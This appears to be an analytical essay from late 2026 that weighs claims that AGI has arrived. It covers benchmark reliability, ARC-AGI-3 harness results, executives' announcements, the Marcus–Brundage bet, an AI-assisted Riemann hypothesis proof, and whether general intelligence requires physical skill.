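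In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2026) collect evidence that benchmark scores are unreliable. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best models scored near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. An audit examined 138 of the problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses material that is harder to train on, leading models scored only about 23% when it came out.

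Memorised solutions inflate models' scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which lowers them. Landgrebe and Smith also acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro has longer, harder problems, so the gap doesn't measure memorisation alone. They still make a good general point that outsiders can rarely rule out that a model has seen a test before. They cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect this.

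New mathematics avoids the problem, because a model can't memorise a proof that doesn't exist yet. In February the evidence that models could produce it was weak. According to a paper that commenters discussed on Leiter Reports, AI had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the right expert could easily have solved them, and some of the solutions might already be in the literature. One commenter wrote that there was no evidence that models could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect any.

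That is much less convincing now. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so the November proof, if it holds up, can't be dismissed as an easy result. Claude's share of the credit depends on what the human mathematician contributed. Even so, the objection that the model has seen the answer is much weaker in mathematics than it was in February. It has weakened less in fields where the main evidence is still a public test.

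### Four replies, ten months later

Chen and colleagues also answer a list of familiar objections. Four of their replies look rather different after the results of 2026.

**World models.** Critics say that language models have no internal picture of the physical world. Chen and colleagues reply that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. There were some embarrassing counterexamples in February, such as the models described by a commenter on Leiter Reports, which drew convincing possums with labelled body parts but pointed the label for "ear" at a foot. The reply has grown stronger since, because robot tests check such predictions directly. GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl 19 times out of 20, which requires some idea of what its movements will do. Its failures with the tight puzzle piece, and the dishes that other models broke,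 suggest that this idea is still rough.

Chen and colleagues concede that language models don't set their own goals or act unprompted, but argue that intelligence doesn't require such agency. The Oracle of Delphi, they say, would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions. Will Conner objected on Daily Nous that general intelligence may well require a system to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly. The oracle example doesn't address this objection, which is about whether a system without those abilities could be general.

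The argument depends less on the example of an oracle than it once did. In the HomeBody experiment, Astra decided where to search an unfamiliar kitchen and made a new plan when a grasp failed, although people supplied the overall goal. That meets much of what Conner asked for. However, OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to be "highly autonomous", so an oracle that only answers questions would not qualify, however wise it was.

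**Learning efficiency.** Children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer this objection by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. That is true of skill at chess, but slow learning does limit generality. Someone who needs ten years for every new game can play only the games they have already learned, and learning a new game is itself one of the cognitive tasks people can do.

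The argument that language models already have general intelligence is weak, but the evidence for its conclusion has become stronger. In the Artificial Analysis robot benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in most of its trials after only five practice episodes per task. This is fast learning, but it depends on the model's earlier training and on notes that somebody has to give back to it.

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently. Chen and colleagues say that this is becoming rarer and that people also have false memories and biases. The philosopher Elisa Freschi replied that models and people make different kinds of mistakes. Another commenter on Daily Nous added that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers are unreliable, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable.

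This reply is about as strong as it was in February. The objection is about whether a model can detect when it is likely to be wrong, so a lower error rate wouldn't answer it. Burnell and colleagues want this ability, metacognition, tested separately.

### Whether AGI is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith go much further than the other critics, arguing that AGI is mathematically impossible. They say a computer can only run mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings, and mathematics can model such systems only partially. They conclude that no program can reproduce what people do.

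The technical core of the argument is a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters of a process that isn't. Every round of a gamble multiplies your money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, the money grows by 5% a round, but a typical gambler loses about 5%:

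$$\frac{1.5 + 0.6}{2} = 1.05 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.95$$

Gamblers who start with $100 have an average of over $13,000 after 100 rounds, but a gambler with equal numbers of wins and losses has about 50 cents. Nearly every gambler ends up with an amount far from the average.

A language model learns from a sample of past data. Its success in training is a good reason to expect it to do well on new data only if that data comes from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations unlike those in any sample, so success in training does not guarantee success in those situations.

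But people don't have a guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say the human brain can respond adequately to new situations without any preparation, and as strict materialists they think the brain is a physical system. The brain was also shaped by a finite past. So the lack of a stable distribution can't be enough to rule out intelligence, because it would rule out human intelligence too.

Defenders of AGI can also appeal to computability. According to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed, a universal computer (he had a quantum computer in mind) can simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so in principle a computer could do whatever a brain does.

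Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. First, the principle is an unproved conjecture. Second, using it would require the equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. Third, a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through life, not a model that can predict an open environment. The third answer is odd, because each person follows only one path through life, and a computer that behaved exactly like one ordinary person would be as generally intelligent as that person.

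The second answer is right, so the principle doesn't give anyone a practical way to build AGI. But this answer also weakens the original claim, because Landgrebe and Smith accept that simulation may be possible in principle and argue only that nobody can obtain the models. At a seminar described in USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence*, they compared AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists can name the law that such a machine would break, but "nobody can find the right model" is a prediction about future research, which needs a different kind of evidence.

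William Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) raises much the same objection to their earlier book. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, argues that they show at most that AGI is practically impossible with today's mathematics. He also questions why AGI would need a perfect copy of the brain. Two programs can sort a list correctly by different methods, so a machine might match human abilities without working the way a brain does. A self-driving car would be worth having if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even without a mathematical proof of safety. Human intelligence varies widely, and an AGI would only have to fall somewhere within that range.

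Landgrebe and Smith predict that well-designed tests will show machines failing on sequences of text that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, the prediction is already false, since almost any long conversation contains sentences that nobody has written before. They more likely mean new kinds of problem, in which case the Riemann proof counts against the prediction to the extent that Claude found it. They concede that the flaws in benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible, and that models keep improving, though more slowly, on tests that resist memorisation.

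## The 2026 announcements that AGI has arrived

Unlike Chen and colleagues, most of the executives who announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived did not argue from a definition. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the claim in March, August and September, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, made it in September at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Huang's March claim used a definition supplied by his interviewer.

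### A billion dollars, but not forever

The podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang when AGI would arrive, defining it as an AI that can create a billion-dollar company. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," according to *From Jensen Huang*, a set of notes on the episode. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, writes that Huang defined the term himself, but Huang was accepting Fridman's definition.

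Huang also read the test generously. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he told Fridman. His example was a little app, written by the AI agent OpenClaw, that a few billion people might use for 50 cents before it went out of business. At that price, the app would need two billion customers to take in a billion dollars. He thought this was possible because most websites of the internet boom were no more sophisticated than what OpenClaw can produce.

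This is a claim that an AI could get lucky once, which may well be true. But one hit product is weak evidence that a system has broad abilities or could manage a company. It's also doubtful that a business about to close would be worth a billion dollars, whatever it had earned. Nobody has yet pointed to a real example. In September, Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that an AI-built company of this size remains "a hypothetical".

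Huang went on to say that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia are "zero percent", as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* records. Nvidia has 43,000 employees, by his count. If the agents had broad, human-level ability, 100,000 of them ought to have some chance of matching what 43,000 people have done. (In fairness, 100,000 people picked at random probably wouldn't build another Nvidia either.)

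Huang doesn't expect AI to replace his engineers. He thinks Nvidia will employ more of them, because writing code is only one of their tasks and their purpose is to solve problems. He compares them to radiologists, whose numbers he says still grew after computers became superhuman at reading scans around 2020. This is a reasonable view of the labour market, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI already outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which is what OpenAI's charter requires of AGI. Huang's claim in March was based on Fridman's definition of AGI and doesn't establish that AI meets the charter's.

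On an Nvidia earnings call in August, Jensen Huang again used the phrase "achieved AGI" and then called the milestone "senseless", according to AInauten's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia achieved AGI, again*.

### Brockman's era and Huang's post

Brockman ended a press briefing on 3 September with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

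Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman's reason is computer use, which he considers a possible start of the AGI era. Astra can work a program through the same screens and menus that people use, so developers no longer have to write a special connector for every application. This makes Astra more general, since much office work consists of moving between programs.

The gain falls well short of the charter's standard. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, according to Business Standard. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. An employee with that record would need someone to check their work, whereas the charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems. To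 show that Astra outperforms humans, OpenAI would also need to compare it with people doing the same work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch.

Shortly before, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, Information Age reports. He still thought it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and said that declaring it would have no significance. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, agreed that AGI is a marketing term, but said it isn't so meaningless to OpenAI, which in his view needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

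On 6 September, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without Brockman's hedges. He said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller is chief executive of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre there. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and it will presumably sell most of those 400,000 chips.

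A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, not to reject it, but in this case there was very little to check. Huang gave no definition and didn't mention the billion-dollar company from March. The number of chips is an indication of Astra's cost but doesn't measure what it can do.

The Next Web contrasts his post with an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the same day. The essay called for extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns. The two men disagree about pace, but not necessarily about whether AGI has arrived, since someone who thought it had would have good reason to want more caution.

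Investors didn't react as if AGI had arrived. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day, although those of CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that share prices are a poor signal because they reflect too many things. He prefers the real interest rate, the return on government bonds after inflation. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow one percentage point faster, real rates should rise by about a point. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of that to spending on data centres. But he also cites a finding by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases.

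This is decent evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but much weaker evidence about whether AGI exists, because a very capable system could take years to spread through the economy, and investors can be wrong.

### Games without instructions

The strongest evidence for the September claims is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, the latest generation of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a set of small turn-based games, which work like this:

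1. The system enters a game it hasn't seen before. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal.
2. It takes an action and sees what changes.
3. From the changes, it works out what the objects do and what it probably has to achieve.
4. It plans a series of moves, carries them out, and revises the plan if something unexpected happens.
5. The test compares the number of actions it used on each level with the number that people needed.

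One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games require only very basic knowledge, so training on most of the internet should help much less than it does on an exam.

ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Excluding people who gave up makes the standard somewhat harder than a typical person's performance. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games describes people collectively, not each player.

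In its best conditions, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model "understands" how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

Astra's notes show that it did this by writing down the positions of objects, the rules and its unfinished plans in its own compact, algebra-like shorthand. Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in a post quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*. He also accepted that Astra looked like a genuine advance.

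These results are impressive by Chollet's standard of efficient learning. But ARC Prize counts only a system's actions inside the game, not its prior knowledge and practice. ARC Prize also publishes some of the games, so developers can prepare for the style of the test.

### 62.7% or 99.9%

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write down, and its private reasoning disappears between requests. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its models. The model was the same in both cases, and ARC Prize varied how much reasoning it was set to do:

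| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous numbers come from different rows of the table. At equal effort, the gap between the two harnesses ranges from 36 points to more than 80. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly matters, and Astra gets nearly everything right even at the lowest setting. So Astra can evidently work out the games. It probably does worse with the Standard harness because it has trouble keeping track of what it has worked out when it has only its own notes.

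Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers object to the higher score because the adapter is proprietary and rivals can't use it. That is a fair objection to using 99.9% to rank Astra against other companies' models, and ARC Prize offers the Standard harness for that purpose. The objection is weaker when Astra is compared with people, because the human players remembered what they had just tried and didn't have to start each turn from a page of notes. The adapter also gives Astra no information about the game, unlike the cursor that supplied distances to Anthropic's models in the robot tests. The higher score is probably the better estimate of how well Astra learns these games, while the lower one better measures its lead over rivals. That lead was still large on the Standard harness, since Fortune gives Claude Opus 5 only 30%.

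ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games cover a small range of skills. The games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, whereas in most jobs part of the work is finding out what the client wants, which may change. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark, before Astra was scored, that saturating it would not prove AGI.

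ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, which Astra hasn't done. This requirement is more debatable. A person who forgot everything between moves except what they had written down would do badly too, and we wouldn't conclude that they lacked general intelligence. But they would be seriously disabled at work, and a model with the same problem needs software to make up for it.

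### Older tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, noted that neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition, a test or a threshold. It also said that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

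For two of the oldest tests, the comparison lists only "prior GPT evidence", meaning evidence from Astra's predecessors. One is the Turing test, which GPT-4.5 had already passed. The other is the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to originate something that its designers can't account for from its design. This standard was demanding for programs that people wrote line by line, but it may be too easy for a neural network, whose developers can seldom explain a particular output in detail.

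It is reasonable to rely on earlier models as evidence of conversational ability, which a newer model is unlikely to have lost. But the society itself warns against mixing up systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Different systems can each have one of the abilities on a list without any of them having the whole list.

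Astra's own results cover reasoning, computer use, browsing, programming, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The society says that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The tests it lists include several that a system can't complete without a body, or can complete only in part:

| Test | What the system has to do | Is a body necessary? |
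|---|---|---|
| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in a strange kitchen | Yes |
| Nilsson's employment test | Perform the jobs people get paid for | For manual jobs |
| Robot Student Test | Take university classes and earn a degree as people do | Yes, if it attends in person |
| Robot Scientist | Form hypotheses and run laboratory experiments | Yes, or control of laboratory machines |
| Waymo's safety research | Drive with fewer crashes than people | Yes, a car |
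| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games | No |
| Atari games | Learn many video games | No |

Astra's robot results don't fill these gaps. Astra directed a humanoid to gather bags of coffee, which is still some way from making a cup. It also drove a car around a parking lot, but that isn't evidence comparable to Waymo's crash statistics.

The comparison is useful as a list of missing evidence, but counting passes would be meaningless because the tests measure such different things and some have no agreed procedure. It also shows how selective the September claims were. Brockman's main reason was computer use, and Huang's post contained no test results.

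### Smarter than which humans?

Walsh told Information Age that he'd "be amazed" if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he was confident an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He thinks ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of what people mean by intelligence. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general.

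Walsh is probably right about the eight-year-old, but "all" is a very demanding standard. The charter's definition requires only "most" economically valuable work, and a system could meet it while failing at things that every child can do. His prediction counts against definitions based on a system's weakest ability, such as the ten-part test by Hendrycks and colleagues, but not much against the charter's.

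Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, says that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter contains a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She says the definition gives care, ethical judgement and democratic reasoning less weight than productivity. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans, at what tasks, and with what tools.

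Her questions about the second definition are hard to answer. The Next Web reports that Brockman used this definition, and if so, he picked the vaguer of the two. Her objection to the charter is weaker. A definition that involves a value judgement can still be tested once somebody has fixed the list of jobs, though people with other values may not care about the result.

Johnson doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge by. This is a good reason to withhold belief, but not to conclude that Astra falls short. If the term has no settled meaning, "AGI has not arrived" is as undefined as "AGI has arrived", so anyone who denies Huang's claim also has to pick a definition.

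### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus did pick one. Hours after Huang's post he replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and he referred to a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set ten tasks at three levels:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions |
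| | Answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies |
| | Write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts |
| | Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction |
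| | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays |
| | Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries |
| | Translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks can't each have a completely separate system, and the budget is limited to about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. A panel of judges will decide the outcome. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

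Brundage will pay $20,000 if he loses, and Marcus only $2,000. Taken at face value, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident to break even:

$$2{,}000\,p = 20{,}000\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 0.91$$

The money is weak evidence of the bettors' confidence, because both have promised to donate their stake even if they win, though to a charity of their own choice. Still, they say the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, so he can't have thought the list was unachievable.

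Hardly any human could reach the threshold of eight successes. A system that could do everything on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do would have six, and it would still need two from the last group. Marcus and Brundage say that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality, but they don't say that seven would be evidence against it. The list is a good way to confirm AGI, but a low score doesn't rule it out.

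Marcus estimated that Astra might satisfy one or two of the ten tasks, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The video-game task is an obvious candidate, given ARC-AGI-3, though those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Translating proofs is another, since Astra helped formalise the Navier–Stokes result. But Marcus and Brundage suggest testing the system on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring it to get all 20 right.

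Roytburg presents Marcus and Brundage's list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition more tangible, and says that such an adult can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Most well-educated adults cannot do this, and Marcus and Brundage put screenplays among the tasks for the most proficient people. They also wrote their list the year before that definition came out.

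### Moving the goalposts

The research firm Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses critics like Marcus of "moving the goalposts". It points out that Marcus helped develop the well-educated-adult definition, but then answered Huang with ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. One reader commenting on the original bet had made a similar complaint, writing that the books, screenplays and discoveries go well beyond what he would expect of AGI.

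The complaint about difficulty is fair, but the complaint that Marcus made his standard harder after seeing Astra's results isn't. He had published the ten tasks 20 months before Astra came out, and an optimist had agreed to them. He had endorsed two standards and chose the harder one when he answered Huang.

He probably didn't need to. The easier standard still requires a full score for storing long-term memories, and Forrester itself says that what Astra learned in the ARC-AGI-3 games "dies with the run". Astra would fail this test too, unless testers counted notes saved by a harness as the model's own memory.

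Forrester wrote down its criteria for AGI in advance, which is good practice, but its first stage of AGI doesn't satisfy its own definition. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that acts autonomously in pursuit of goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It then divided AGI into stages. The first, "competent AGI", only has to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, and Forrester says Astra has reached this stage. A system that works in one domain under close supervision is neither general nor autonomous.

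Forrester also mixes up part of its evidence by crediting Astra with writing its own software libraries during the run that scored 62.7%. According to ARC Prize, Astra built those tools in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run code. ARC Prize treats results from that harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had nothing similar.

The charge that critics keep raising the bar still has some merit. Researchers once treated the Turing test as a serious standard, but few sceptics changed their minds when models began to pass it. ARC Prize is already planning harder tests to follow ARC-AGI-3. This is reasonable for a benchmark, whose purpose is to find what AI still can't do. A critic who claims that AGI hasn't arrived, by contrast, should say in advance what would change his mind. Marcus has done so, and his bet with Brundage runs until the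 end of 2027.

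## Whether general intelligence requires skill in the physical world

Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of their bet. LeCun thinks claims of superintelligence fail on those tasks, and he told Musk so on 22 November 2026. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, had released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns* quotes Musk as writing, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived." El Cronista (2026) notes that he didn't say which model he meant or give specific evidence.

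Hours later LeCun answered that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", meaning cars that drive themselves everywhere and in all conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while Musk has billions of hours of training data. He then brought up the eight-year-old and cats, and called the result "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", according to NDTV.

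### What the checkers confirmed

The proof is now very unlikely to contain a hidden logical error. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles and proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

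Human understanding of the proof lags behind its verification. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts that the proof has passed formal verification but expects reaching "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. According to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the institute's president told the BBC that it hasn't decided whether to pay the $1 million it offers for a solution. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Other people have cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and this shorter version also passed independent checks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

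Alpöge deserves some of the credit. By his account, he steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is therefore very strong evidence that Claude has mathematical ability, but not that it picks its own problems and strategy.

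It is also awkward for LeCun, who argued in May that real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reported his argument, in which he cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." Claude had trained on a great deal of mathematics, as every mathematician has, but it could not have trained on the answer, which didn't exist yet.

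### LeCun's argument

His post is short, so some of the steps have to be filled in:

1. A superintelligent system could learn what ordinary people learn, with about as little practice.
2. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.
3. Developers have billions of hours of driving data and still have no car that drives everywhere unaided.
4. An eight-year-old can do physical tasks, with no training for them, that no robot comes close to doing.
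5. So today's AI is not superintelligent.

LeCun was already using this standard before the proof. In April 2024 he said that if AI systems were smarter than humans, they could learn to drive in under a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*. But he has a commercial interest in the standard. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that his start-up, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models" that predict the consequences of actions, as an alternative to language models.

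The argument is weakest where it moves from the third step to the conclusion, because two different systems are involved. The billions of hours of driving data belong to companies that train networks to drive. Claude is a language model, and its failure to drive a car would be informative only if someone had tried to teach it. LeCun could answer that a real superintelligence should be able to design a good driving system itself. That is a fair requirement for superintelligence, the term Musk used, but it is a lot to demand of AGI, since no single human could do it either.

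LeCun's comparison with an eight-year-old is right if it refers to the range of tasks a child can do. Sunday's robot folds laundry in strangers' homes with 99% success, which is probably better than most eight-year-olds. But an eight-year-old can walk into an unfamiliar house and do dozens of things on request, including ones nobody has shown her. Skild's S1, which is meant to learn new tasks from a single video, still gets a third of the steps wrong.

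### Seventeen years of practice

One reader replied to LeCun that "technically the 17 year old had 17 years of training". This is true, and it makes the figure of 20 hours misleading. At 16 waking hours a day, she has had

$$17 \times 365 \times 16 \approx 99{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

of experience before her first lesson. But every billion hours of driving data is still about 10,000 times as much as that, so counting her childhood doesn't close the gap.

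She spent almost none of those 99,000 hours driving. She learned how objects move and how people behave when they are about to step off a kerb, and she applied that knowledge to driving. LeCun thinks today's systems lack this kind of transfer, so the reply partly supports him.

If her childhood counts as background, though, a language model's training on text and images should too. The fair comparison is then how much extra practice each needs. GPT-6.2 Astra had only five practice episodes per task before its successes in the Artificial Analysis robot benchmark, far fewer than one would expect from LeCun's argument. But most of those successes came from four of the ten tasks, and the public evidence of Astra driving is limited to a parking lot. A direct test would be to give a general model 20 hours in a car with an instructor's brake, then a driving exam in a town it had never seen.

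### Robotaxis

Another reader told LeCun that "superhuman self driving cars" already exist and are taking paying customers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has about 4,000 vehicles in more than ten American cities and provides over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports data from California's regulator showing about 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September. If a car counts as a robot, these figures are much better evidence of a "ChatGPT moment" in adoption than humanoid sales are.

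Waymo publishes its own safety analysis, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of the company, released a smaller study in July. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* describes the institute's results:

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
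| Injury crashes, compared with human drivers | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes serious enough to report to police | Not given | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | Not given |

The close agreement on injury crashes is reassuring. The 68% reduction is based on only 64 Waymo crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was too small to mean much.

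Some critics object that the comparison is between new cars full of sensors and an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so it mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. They have a point about the cause, but the cause doesn't matter to a passenger who wants to arrive uninjured.

The more important limit is that the cars are "Level 4" vehicles, which need no human supervision but work only in certain places and conditions. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and the company notes that it practically never snows in the areas it covers, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. A newly licensed teenager is a worse driver than a Waymo car in Phoenix, but she can drive to a snowy town she has never visited.

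The reader was right about safety, and LeCun was right that nobody has built a car that can go anywhere. But Waymo's success weakens his argument in another way, because its cars drive more safely than people and can't do anything else. A narrow system can therefore master a hard physical skill, and if driving doesn't take general intelligence, it is a poor test for it.

### Three ways a body could matter

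LeCun's post doesn't explain why physical skill should matter in the first place. People who think it does could mean any of these:

- A body is part of what intelligence is.
- Physical skill is evidence that a system understands the world.
- Physical work is part of what an AGI has to be able to do.

Three cases help tell them apart: a person with paralysis, a person who can act only through a slow remote-controlled arm, and a cat.

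**A body as part of intelligence.** Somebody who loses the use of her arms and legs doesn't become less intelligent. Stephen Hawking did theoretical physics for decades while almost completely paralysed. Someone who thinks intelligence requires a body might say that such people first developed their minds by moving around, but children born without the use of their limbs also grow up to be intelligent. Those children can still see and hear, so one could still claim that a mind has to have *perceived* the world. But language models that take in images and video at least partly meet that much weaker requirement. The person with the remote arm is as intelligent as she was before she sat down at the controls. The cat fully meets the requirement of having a body, but that doesn't show whether its intelligence is general.

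Chen and colleagues, in their *Nature* commentary, dismiss the demand for a body as anthropocentric bias. That is a good answer to the claim that having a body is part of intelligence, since people readily credit Hawking with intelligence, but not to the other two claims, which are about what a system understands and what it can do.

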